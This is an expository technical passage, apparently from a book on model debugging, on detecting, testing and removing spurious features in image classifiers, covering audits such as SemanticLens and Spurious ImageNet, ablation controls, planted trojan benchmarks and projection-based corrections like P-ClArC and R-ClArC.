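When experts know what a classifier should look for, an engineer can compare the classifier's features with their criteria. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to do this for a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, which they had trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions. They translated each letter of the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, into a visible concept.

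| Letter | Criterion | Concept in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | Asymmetric lesion |
| B | Border | Ragged border |
| C | Colour | Blue-white veil |
| D | Diameter | Large lesion |
| E | Evolving | Crusty surface |

Dreyer and colleagues added concepts for benign and other conditions, and a list of unwanted concepts from earlier studies: hairs, sticking plasters, reddish skin, rulers, dark picture corners and marks drawn on the skin. They matched the concepts to the network's neurons as in any SemanticLens search, but with a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. They gave each neuron two scores, one for its best match among the wanted concepts and one for its best match among the unwanted ones. They also computed how much each neuron contributed to each predicted class.

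The network had neurons for blue-white veils and irregular streaks, which are signs of melanoma, and for regular borders, which are a sign of a benign lesion. But neuron 403 responded to rulers, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 272 to red skin. The plaster and red-skin features contributed strongly to the answer "other", while the ruler features contributed slightly more to "melanoma". In total, the researchers labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer as unwanted.

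This is good evidence that the network encodes these features, but weaker evidence of how much they matter. Dreyer and colleagues report each concept's highest importance in the test set, so a feature that mattered in only a few images could look very important. Their later experiments also complicate the result for red skin. After they removed the 40 neurons, adding a reddish tint to clean test images still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. A feature that supports "other" should have made those images easier to classify. The tint may also have changed the apparent colour of the lesions, which would make it a poor imitation of red skin.

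Rulers and plasters were on the list of potential problems from the start, so the audit only showed which neurons encoded them and which class they supported. To find problems that nobody has listed, the engineer has to inspect the neurons that match neither list, which is how Dreyer and colleagues found the palm trees associated with oxen in ImageNet.

They then checked 26 more ImageNet classes against lists of valid concepts. In every class, some of the important neurons responded to concepts not on the list, such as snow for "shovel" or a child for "screwdriver".

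### A search through all of ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for unwanted features in 2022, and later studies still use their results as a reference. They looked for ways in which training images of the same class differ, rather than starting with a list of concepts, and asked a person to judge the differences that most affected the classifier.

They began with the last layer of a ResNet-50. For class $k$, they multiplied each neuron's value by its weight for that class:

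$$\psi_k(x) = (w_{k1} z_1, \dots, w_{kd} z_d).$$

The sum of these numbers, plus a constant, is the class score. Neuhaus and colleagues then applied *principal component analysis* to all training images of the class. This method subtracts the class average, $\bar\psi_k$, and finds the directions along which the images vary most, each at right angles to the others. The direction $v_l$ adds the following amount to an image's class score:

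$$\alpha_l = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l \cdot (\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k).$$

For example, suppose there are two neurons, the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and a picture with a bird feeder differs from the average hummingbird picture by (4, 3). The direction then contributes 1.4 × 5 = 7 to the score for "hummingbird".

A class has up to 2,048 such directions, far too many to inspect. For each of the 128 with the most variation, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. If the resulting image showed a bird feeder but no bird, and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feature was probably harmful. Like Barlow, the method relies on a robust network, because an ordinary one would produce only noise.

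A machine learning researcher then looked at the ten directions per class whose artificial images the network had classified most confidently. For each, the researcher saw the artificial image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if:

- the artificial image mainly showed something other than the class;
- all five training images contained that thing;
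- the heatmaps mostly highlighted it instead of the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them, leaving 322 features in 233 classes. They included graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus plants for koalas and bird feeders for hummingbirds. A whole feeder was visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%.

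To test the features on real photographs, the researchers sorted the nine million OpenImages pictures by $\alpha_l$ and looked for ones that showed the feature but not the class. They found 77 pictures without a hummingbird that the robust network and three ordinary networks all classified as "hummingbird". Many showed only red flowers. In other pictures, bees were sitting on a feeder, and the networks chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. The three ordinary networks had different designs, so the errors more likely come from the training data than from a peculiarity of the robust network.

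Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from pictures that contain a spurious feature but not the class object. It has 75 pictures for each of 100 features. A classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a real picture of the class above one with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart scores 0.5. The researchers selected pictures that at least two of the four networks had misclassified, so the score doesn't measure how often a classifier would get a typical photograph of a bird feeder wrong.

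Their correction, *SpuFix*, needs no retraining and no labels beyond the 13 hours of inspection. It subtracts the contribution of each spurious direction from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} - \sum_{l\,\text{spurious}} \max(\alpha_l, 0).$$

In the bird feeder example, a "hummingbird" score of 12 would drop to 5. SpuFix transfers the correction to another network by finding the direction in that network's $\psi_k$ that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class. The calculation resembles the covariance formula for concept activation vectors, with $\alpha_l$ in place of a yes-or-no label.

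| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used in the search | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| ViT-B, transformer | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0.850 → 0.859 |
| ViT-B, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 86.0% → 85.9% | 0.917 → 0.925 |
| VOLO-D5, transformer | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
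| ViT-L, first trained as part of CLIP | 88.2% → 88.2% | 0.912 → 0.914 |

Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model, since it barely reduces accuracy. But it worked much better on the network in which they had found the features, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score, compared with a fifth for VOLO-D5 and a tenth or less for the other four networks. The two ViT-B rows suggest that the choice of training data matters more. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas.

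The search also misses features that are equally strong in every image of a class, because principal component analysis subtracts the class average. An earlier search by Singla and Feizi would be better at catching these features, because it ranked neurons by their average contribution to the class. It reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes under looser criteria, but missed the bird feeder.

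### Replacing inspection with a rule

Recent methods try to reduce the human work further. *ConceptScope* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of ImageNet and measures how strongly each feature is present in each image of a dataset. A language model then describes the features. This can show that bird feeders often appear in a dataset's images of hummingbirds, but it doesn't show whether a particular classifier relies on them.

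*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits the representations in a layer of the classifier into concept directions, then uses gradients on held-out images, without group labels, to probe how the network uses them. Suppressing the concepts identified this way substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. These datasets are useful tests because the right answer is known, but each has a single, very strong spurious feature that researchers chose in advance.

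Chen and colleagues propose an explicit rule for labeling features, based on their cross-layer transcoder (CLT). For each class, they first find the CLT feature with the most influence on the class score. They then measure how strongly each earlier feature is connected to this target feature, and how often the two are active in the same images of the class. These two measurements together determine the earlier feature's label.

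| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong connection** | "Causal" | "Spurious" |
| **Weak connection** | "Non-discriminative" | No label |

Chen and colleagues treated a feature as suspicious if the network gave it a lot of weight for a class it seldom accompanies. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, they report finding two such features: graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both match features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found.

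However, the premise fails for the most dangerous shortcuts, because networks learn a spurious feature most easily when it appears in nearly all images of a class. On Waterbirds, for example, the rule would probably label water as "causal". The rule works for the bird feeder because so few hummingbird pictures contain one.

Chen and colleagues try to avoid this problem by measuring co-activation on images from ImageNet and two other collections, LVIS and Visual Genome. This helps only if the other collections show the class in different surroundings. Everyday photographs of freight cars probably have similar backgrounds wherever they come from, and a hospital may have only one collection of images.

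The rule can also flag legitimate features that are rare. For instance, if few training pictures show a hummingbird from below, a feature for its underside could have a strong connection and low co-activation. Chen and colleagues warn that strong connections can also arise between features that are rarely active together, simply because their directions overlap. Elsewhere in their study, they multiply the connections by co-activation to suppress these accidental connections. The rule instead selects strong connections with low co-activation, so it could flag accidental ones.

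Two examples aren't enough to show how often these problems occur. Chen and colleagues don't report how many spurious features the rule missed or how many of its warnings were false. The 322 features from the earlier ImageNet search would have been a natural test set. When the researchers corrected a classifier on Waterbirds, they chose which features to remove by comparing features from training images with water and land backgrounds, rather than by using the rule. This comparison requires someone to sort the images by background.

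### Deciding which features are illegitimate

Chen and colleagues describe their search as automatic, but its rule replaces a human judgement with an assumption about co-activation. Other methods leave that judgement to a person, either before the search, as in the melanoma audit, or after it, as in SpRAy.

Existing annotations sometimes supply the judgement of which features are unwanted. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) uses the boxes that ImageNet's annotators drew around objects. The method removes the 196 patches of each correctly classified picture one at a time and records how much the network's confidence in the right class falls. It then divides the average drop for patches outside the box by the average for those inside. A ratio above 1 counts as evidence of a spurious correlation. For example, average drops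 of 0.004 outside and 0.002 inside give a ratio of 2. The method uncovered watermarks and misleading backgrounds in ImageNet, but it treats everything inside the box as legitimate, including a watermark printed across the object, and everything outside as suspect.

Whether a feature is unwanted depends on the task, so no measurement of the network can settle it. In the melanoma audit, the ruler was an unwanted feature. Yet the D in the ABCDE rule stands for diameter, which a doctor who has only a photograph needs a scale to judge. A classifier that used the ruler to measure the lesion would be doing what dermatologists do, while one that treated the ruler's presence as a sign of cancer would be relying on how the photographer worked. A neuron that responds to rulers could serve either purpose. Similarly, red skin is a distraction when detecting melanoma but would be a symptom when detecting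 inflammation.

A feature can even be unwanted for one class and useful for another in the same network. Dreyer and colleagues found that their ImageNet classifier used wheels to recognise oxen, presumably because many of the oxen in the training pictures were pulling carts. But wheels are also a good way to recognise sports cars, so deleting the wheel neurons to correct the ox class would probably make the network worse at recognising cars.

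## Testing whether a suspected feature causes the errors

The searches described so far identify a suspected feature, such as a neuron that responds to forest and is active whenever the network mistakes a waterbird for a landbird. But the neuron may be active during these errors without causing them. Every waterbird in this error slice has land behind it, so neurons that respond to bamboo, leaf shadows or the colour green will probably all be active. Suppose the bamboo neuron has the value 5 and the green neuron 3, and their last-layer weights for "waterbird" are 0 and −2. The bamboo neuron is more active, but it adds 0 × 5 = 0 to the waterbird score, while the green neuron adds −2 × 3 = −6.

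For a feature just before the last layer, the engineer can use this multiplication to determine whether it causes the error. For a feature in an earlier layer, later layers may amplify it or cancel it out, so the engineer has to change something and see whether the network's answer changes. The weakest test is to change the feature inside the network. A stronger one is to change the property in the image that the feature represents, and the most ambitious is to search for the smallest change to the image that changes the answer.

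### Ablation and its controls

*Ablation* means setting a feature to zero, or to its average value over many images, and running the network again. If the errors disappear, that is evidence that the feature contributed to them. Removing any part of the network's representation will change some answers, so the engineer should also ablate the same number of random features and compare the results.

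Chen and colleagues ablated ten cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features per ImageNet class in CLIP and two other vision transformers. The table gives the accuracy.

| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | Transformer trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Top ten by connection strength and co-activation | 22% | 62% | 44% |
| Top ten by connection strength only | 48% | 67% | 60% |
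| Top ten by co-activation only | 50% | 72% | 62% |

The features that the full method selected clearly matter to all three models, though much less in DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2. But random features are a weak control, because the CLT has 6,144 features per layer and only about 35 are active at a time, so most of the random features were already inactive on the image.

A stricter control is to ablate other strongly active features. Chen and colleagues did this when correcting a CLIP-based classifier on Waterbirds. Ablating the features they had linked to the background raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen, highly active features lowered it to 22%, while accuracy for landbirds on land rose to 100%, presumably because the classifier now called almost everything a landbird. Removing active features can therefore shift accuracy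 by more than 20 points, whatever they represent. The control makes the improvement to 71% more convincing, and it also shows that a large drop in accuracy would prove little without such a control.

It helps to predict a more specific effect than a fall in accuracy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a 2025 study, looked for spurious features in seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, then ablated the ones it found, such as graffiti for "freight car". The model relied less on the shortcuts and lost little overall accuracy, as one would expect if the features had been identified correctly.

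### When the region matters but the feature doesn't

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* compared ablation inside a convolutional network with changes to the input picture. The network classified aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The author, Deepshik Sharma, picked eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Each picture had a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and Sharma took the 50 test patches that most activated each feature.

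| Change | Predictions that flipped | Same change at random |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 block around it | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero across the whole picture | 0% | 0% |

The SAE features pointed to regions that the classifier relied on. The second row probably overstates their importance somewhat, because a random block may fall on sky or runway, while the selected block is normally on the aircraft. A block also covers up to 18% of the image, so blurring the landing gear may blur part of an engine too. The effect varied a lot between features. Blurring the block changed 54% of predictions for a feature that mostly responded to the fairings under the wing, but 4% for one that responded to the landing gear of the Boeing 737.

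Ablating a feature by setting it to zero did not change any predictions. To avoid blaming the feature for the SAE's reconstruction errors, Sharma compared each result with a run in which the SAE rebuilt the representation without any ablation. Relative to that baseline, the score for the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average, compared with 4.5 for the blurred block. Sharma attributes this to the classifier combining evidence from many features and positions, so that the others make up for a missing one. If so, ablating one feature at a time can miss a real cause, and the engineer should also ablate groups of related features.

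### Changing the property in the image

An edit to the image tests the property itself, without relying on anyone having named the right feature. Removing the copyright tag from the horse picture was a test of this kind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the reverse edit into a score. Take images that the classifier $f$ does not assign to class $k$, add the suspected signal, and count how many move to that class:

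$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with the signal}) = k \;\big|\; f(x) \neq k\big).$$

If adding a hospital tag to 200 X-rays changes the model's prediction for 180 of them to the class that had the tag in training, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score stayed below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested.

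Waterbirds allows an especially clean comparison, because researchers can paste the same bird onto either background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, in this way. After training on the usual 95/5 split, the network recognised 91% of the waterbirds on water and 46% of the same birds on land. The background must account for this 45-point gap, because nothing else differed between the two sets of test pictures. After training on evenly mixed backgrounds, the network recognised 83% on water and 84% on land.

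They also pasted coloured patches onto malignant skin lesions, which never had patches in the training data. Accuracy on these lesions fell from 57% to 37%. However, any foreign object might confuse the network, or the patch might have covered useful skin. Pasting a plain grey patch of the same size would be a good control. The reddish tint test in the melanoma audit had a similar weakness.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

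Both tests above require a suspect. A *counterfactual explainer* doesn't. As Delzer and Bender describe it, such a method constructs a minimally changed version of an image that flips the model's decision, and a person then compares the two versions. In symbols, it looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures how different the images are.

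A made-up last layer with two features shows why the result is informative. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is $3z_1 + z_2 - 2$, where $z_1$ stands for water and $z_2$ for webbed feet. A gull at sea with $z = (2, 1)$ scores 5. The shortest path to a score of zero runs parallel to the weight vector (3, 1) and ends at (0.5, 0.5). The water value falls by 1.5 and the feet value by 0.5, so most of the change is in the feature the classifier relies on most.

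With pixels, the smallest change is usually faint noise that nobody could describe. Explainers therefore tend to use an image generator to keep the result realistic. If the generated picture shows the same gull with the sea replaced by grass, the engineer has found the background shortcut without having thought of it beforehand. But the generator can introduce faults of its own. One that has rarely seen gulls on grass may alter the bird together with the background, and then it's unclear which change flipped the answer. The engineer can check by making each change separately. (One of the corrections that Delzer and Bender compare retrains the network on counterfactual images.)

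Tests will often show that a network relies on a mixture of relevant and spurious concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that a significant share of its explanations were only partly plausible because they included spurious concepts, such as water in images of ships, alongside relevant ones.

### Where networks encode shortcuts

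The mixture also exists inside the network, which helps explain why ablating a single feature often does so little. Le and colleagues measured it with a *neuron spurious score*. For each neuron, they computed a heatmap over the image, kept the most strongly highlighted area, and asked how much of it lay on the coloured patch or the background. If $b_{ij}$ is the highlighted area for neuron $i$ in image $j$, and $m_j$ is the spurious region, the score is

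$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|b_{ij} \cap m_j|}{|b_{ij}|}.$$

In the ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, neurons' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons scoring above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and those scoring below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion. Many neurons with scores in between highlighted the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others, as in the group's earlier study.

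Le and colleagues ablated the purest neurons by setting the last-layer weights of all neurons with purity above 0.7 to zero. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a pasted patch rose only from 37% to 40%, so the network must have relied on the patch mostly through other neurons.

They then pruned connections throughout the network, using training data that excluded the benign images with patches. This nearly removed the patch's effect. Accuracy on malignant lesions was now 45% with the patch and 49% without it, but accuracy without it had been 57% before pruning. The pruned connections had apparently carried information about cancer as well as patches.

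In vision transformers, Le and colleagues could not find a clear set of neurons that encoded only the spurious feature. The average score in the transformer ViT-B/16 was 0.23 on skin lesions and 0.14 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 in the ResNet-18. They suggest that attention spreads each neuron's focus across the image. In one layer, for example, several attention heads linked parts of the lesion to the coloured patch.

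The low scores are weaker evidence of mixing than they seem. A heatmap spread evenly over a Waterbirds picture would score about the background's share of the picture, which is usually far more than 0.14. An empty heatmap also scores zero, so some neurons may have scored low because the heatmap method found nothing. The transformers certainly relied on the patch, however. ViT-B/16 recognised only 16% of the malignant lesions with a pasted patch, fewer than any convolutional network did.

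### Planted bugs

Nobody knows the full cause of a real bug, so it's hard to tell whether a debugging method has found it. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a bug themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in a training set in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The resulting network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them, which confirmed that the network had learned to classify by background.

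Heatmaps highlighted the background, but this didn't reliably help people. In one study, 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for sale. With two of the heatmap methods, the median rating was 2 for the buggy model and 4 for a sound one. With a third method, both models got a median rating of 3. When the bug was wrong training labels, participants rejected the model, but mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

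In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. Heatmaps and concept activation vectors (CAVs) could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them, but were less effective for the blur. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the signal in models that didn't rely on it. Among 200 participants, none of the explanations helped those who hadn't been told about possible spurious signals. For those who had been told, only CAVs helped, and only when the signal was visible.

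Casper, Li and colleagues made the bugs rarer and more varied in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 *trojans* in a ResNet-50, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class. The triggers were pasted patches, changes of visual style, or ordinary objects. For example, the network might classify a picture containing a fork as "cicada". Sixteen heatmap methods mostly struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating pasted triggers, even on images that contained them.

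Methods that generate images to reveal the trigger did better. Casper and colleagues showed each method's results to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Visualising the internal neurons most associated with the target class was less useful than visualising the class output directly. Casper and colleagues think this is because several neurons usually represent a trigger together, and because many of the neurons shown had little to do with it. An engineer who looks for a bug by browsing single neurons may therefore miss it.

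Entries in a follow-up contest, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), were more successful. One set a new record on the 12 trojans, and two of the five identified all four additional triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of those two was TextCAVs, which uses CLIP to compute a CAV from text and needs no example images. But both entries that found all four secret triggers also compared the network with a clean one, without trojans. An engineer with a naturally occurring bug rarely has a clean network for comparison, since any network trained on the same data would probably have the same bug. Style triggers were still hard to identify, which suggests that colour casts and textures could be harder to diagnose than objects.

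A planted bug is also easier to find than many real ones, because trojans tend to create unusually strong associations. But benchmarks with planted bugs may unfairly penalize a method that finds a different bug. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), clean models often learn spurious correlations that look like trojans and trigger the detectors. The programme counted these as false positives, though they might be what someone debugging the model wants to find.

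The largest of these benchmarks, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), contains 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance. One model, for example, is a bird detector that gives lower scores when there's no beach. An AI agent proposes a cause, generates images with and without it, and revises its hypothesis if the scores don't differ as predicted. When the reliance was strong, a language model given the right answers chose the agent's descriptions over those of earlier methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

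Li and colleagues also built ten models with two planted causes. When a bench detector needed both wood and a beach, the agent found both causes in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Removing one cause at a time also misses causes when either is enough, because the wood still produces a high score after the beach is removed.

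These 130 models can't be used to test methods that look inside a network, however. Each combines an ordinary object detector with a second model that lowers the detector's score when the attribute is missing, so there is no internally learned shortcut to find. A medical experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) comes closer to a suitable test. Every training X-ray with a collapsed lung also shows a chest drain, and AI agents rate SAE features from 0 (evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious). The agents judge a feature only by where it is active, so a high rating marks it as suspect but doesn't show that it causes errors.

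### What would prove the diagnosis wrong

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an explanation is useful for debugging only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong. They ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. "This neuron seems to be about land" meets none of these. A claim about the Waterbirds network that did might go as follows:

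> These five neurons represent the land background. Setting them to their average values will raise accuracy for waterbirds on land by at least ten points and change accuracy for waterbirds on water by less than two. Doing the same to five other, equally active neurons will not produce this result. The claim is wrong if results on new pictures contradict these predictions.

The numbers are arbitrary, but the engineer has to choose them before running the test. Otherwise almost any change in accuracy can be taken as confirmation.

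Lee and colleagues think that many current explanations are inadequate. Intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. In one language model, researchers had linked a feature to refusing requests in chats, but the link did not hold in ordinary web text. Of the four families of methods they assess, Lee and colleagues consider only concept bottleneck models clearly falsifiable. Even that seems generous given leakage, because overwriting the value for "webbed feet" may also erase any other information encoded in it.

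The stable unit could be a group of features, as long as the engineer specifies its members in advance. Requiring a single neuron or SAE feature could be too strict, since the aircraft and skin-lesion results suggest that many causes are spread over several.

A harder problem is that two explanations can fit the same data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors. A neuron that is active for these doctors could represent the profession or the gender, and it is impossible to tell which from texts like those in the training data. Similarly, a neuron that is active for waterbirds on water could respond to the bird or to the water. To find out which, the engineer needs pictures that show one without the other, and the Waterbirds training set has very few of those.

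## Removing a feature from a trained network

Once a test has confirmed that a feature causes errors, the repair that takes the least computation is to stop the feature from influencing the answer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. SpuFix, for example, subtracts the bird feeder's contribution from the "hummingbird" score. Such repairs need little or no training, but they work well only if the engineer can remove the feature without also removing useful information. This is probably often difficult, because some neurons respond to the coloured patch in some skin pictures and to the lesion in others.

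### Projecting out a direction

Anders and colleagues proposed *Projective Class Artifact Compensation* (P-ClArC) in 2020. It starts from a unit-length concept activation vector (CAV) $v$ for the spurious feature. Here, $a$ is an image's representation (earlier formulas called it $z$), and $z$ is a fixed reference point, the average representation of images without the spurious feature.

The number $v \cdot a$ measures how far the image lies along the spurious direction. P-ClArC replaces it with the typical value for clean images, $v \cdot z$, and changes as little else as possible. The shortest way to do this is to move along $v$ itself:

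$$a' = a + t\,v, \qquad \text{with } v \cdot a' = v \cdot z.$$

Because $v$ has length 1, $v \cdot a' = v \cdot a + t$. So $t$ must equal $-v \cdot (a - z)$, which gives

$$a' = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big).$$

If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a = (5, 5)$ and $z = (1, 2)$, then $a - z = (4, 3)$, and its component along $v$ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84) from $a$ leaves $a' = (2.12, 1.16)$. The component of $a'$ along $v$ is 2.2, the same as that of $z$. Its component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is still 1, as it was for $a$.

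The method assumes that $v$ points in the right direction and that the network encodes every other concept at right angles to it. If so, clean images already have a value close to $v \cdot z$, and the projection hardly moves them.

Even a perfect projection can leave the network with wrong answers, because the later layers still have weights that suit the old representation. The made-up classifier from the previous section computes its "waterbird" score as 3 × water + feet − 2. A gull at sea with a water value of 2 and a feet value of 1 scores 5. If clean images have an average water value of 0, the projected gull scores 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and so does the same gull on land. The background no longer affects the score, but the classifier now misclassifies both gulls as landbirds. Further training of the later layers could fix this by increasing the weight for feet.

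Anders and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe P-ClArC as suppressing a feature, not unlearning it, and don't expect it to make a network generalise better. They also offer a version with training, A-ClArC, which adds the spurious direction to randomly chosen images of all classes and then fine-tunes the later layers. The direction stops predicting the class, so the network learns to ignore it. (In Delzer and Bender's comparison, which included P-ClArC, retraining on counterfactual images was the most consistently effective correction.)

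P-ClArC is hard to test on natural images because adding a feature such as a mannequin's head to thousands of photographs is difficult. Anders and colleagues instead added the feature's CAV to the network's internal representations. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, adding the "mannequin head" vector lowered the average score of the right class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score of "stole", a kind of shawl, from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11. This recovery is partly expected, since the projection removes the same direction that the test added, so the researchers also checked heatmaps of unaltered pictures. Projection worked better in an earlier layer for a grey picture border and in a later one for mannequin heads.

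### Replacing a concept instead of deleting it

An engineer can also tell the network what to put in the feature's place. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted a method that David Bau and others had developed for image generators. They treat a layer as a lookup table, in which the representation that goes in is a *key* and the one that comes out is a *value*. To make a network treat snowy roads like ordinary roads, they change the layer's weights $W$ so that the key for snow, $k$, produces the value for road, $r$. For a linear layer and a single key, the edit is

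$$W' = W + \frac{(r - Wk)\,u^\top}{u \cdot k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $r$. For any other key, the output changes in proportion to that key's overlap with $u$. The method computes $u$ from $k$ and statistics of the layer's other keys, so that common keys overlap with $u$ as little as possible.

For example, suppose the layer initially returns its input unchanged, $k = (1, 0)$, $r = (0, 2)$ and $u = k$. After the edit, snow produces (0, 2), while a concept with the key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1). But a concept with the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with snow's, now produces (0, 2) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

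Santurkar and colleagues needed only one edited picture for this. They replaced the road in a photograph of a police van with a snow texture, and used the two versions to get the key and the value. The edit reduced a VGG-16's errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, whereas fine-tuning on the same picture did not. The edit did little damage elsewhere. On 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three more pictures misclassified.

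They also corrected a spurious feature in CLIP, which classified household objects as iPods if they had a piece of paper with the word "iPod" attached. Mapping the written word to a blank area, again with one example, fixed all of these errors in their test. In a larger set of artificial tests, editing with three examples from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the same examples usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

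The engineer has to know which concept causes the error and what should replace it. Treating snow as road makes sense when classifying vehicles, but Santurkar and colleagues warn against such an edit if the network also has classes that it can recognise only by the snow.

### When the direction carries something else

Both repairs do damage when the spurious direction overlaps with a useful one. Let a useful concept have the direction $u$, also of length 1, and let $c = u \cdot v$ be its overlap with the spurious direction. The projection leaves $u - c\,v$. A last layer that reads the concept along $u$ then registers only

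$$u \cdot (u - c\,v) = 1 - c^2$$

of its former strength. An overlap of 0.3 costs 9% of the signal, but an overlap of 0.8 costs 64%.

Anders and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that classified faces as male or female and had learned to associate shirt collars with men. They computed a CAV from pictures of men with and without collars. Adding this vector to the test pictures' representations raised the average predicted probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC then lowered it to 0.40, well below the original 0.51. The vector probably also encoded other things that appear with collars, since the heatmaps showed some response to uncovered ears. In some pictures of women, the projection even increased the collar's influence.

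Another vector was supposed to represent pictures with rounded corners, but all these pictures showed the same person in the same blue stole. In a later layer, P-ClArC mainly reduced the influence of the stole, which was the object the network had to recognise.

Removing a feature can leave a network with very low accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) compared several corrections on networks that had learned to rely on planted patterns. In its two sets of results, P-ClArC reached only 16.9% and 8.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 76.8% and 75.7% for A-ClArC.

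### Correcting only when a condition is met

If most images don't contain the spurious feature, there's no need to alter their representations. In 2024, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, in *Reactive Model Correction*, introduced R-ClArC, which first runs the network normally and applies the projection only if a condition holds:

$$a' = \begin{cases} a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big) & \text{if the condition holds,} \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

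R-ClArC's condition for removing a feature can be that the network has predicted a class associated with the feature, that a separate detector has found the feature in the image, or both. Suppose a network recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the hurdle direction might also remove stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. With a class condition, R-ClArC would remove the hurdle direction only after the network had predicted "horse".

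Bareeva and colleagues first checked whether other concepts lie at right angles to the spurious direction, as P-ClArC assumes. They used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, and taught the network to link a green box to class 1 by adding the box to a third of the class 0 training pictures and relabelling them as class 1. If the assumption held, clean pictures would hardly differ along the "green box" direction, but they varied considerably, and those of class 1 had high values. In skin pictures from ISIC2019, a direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

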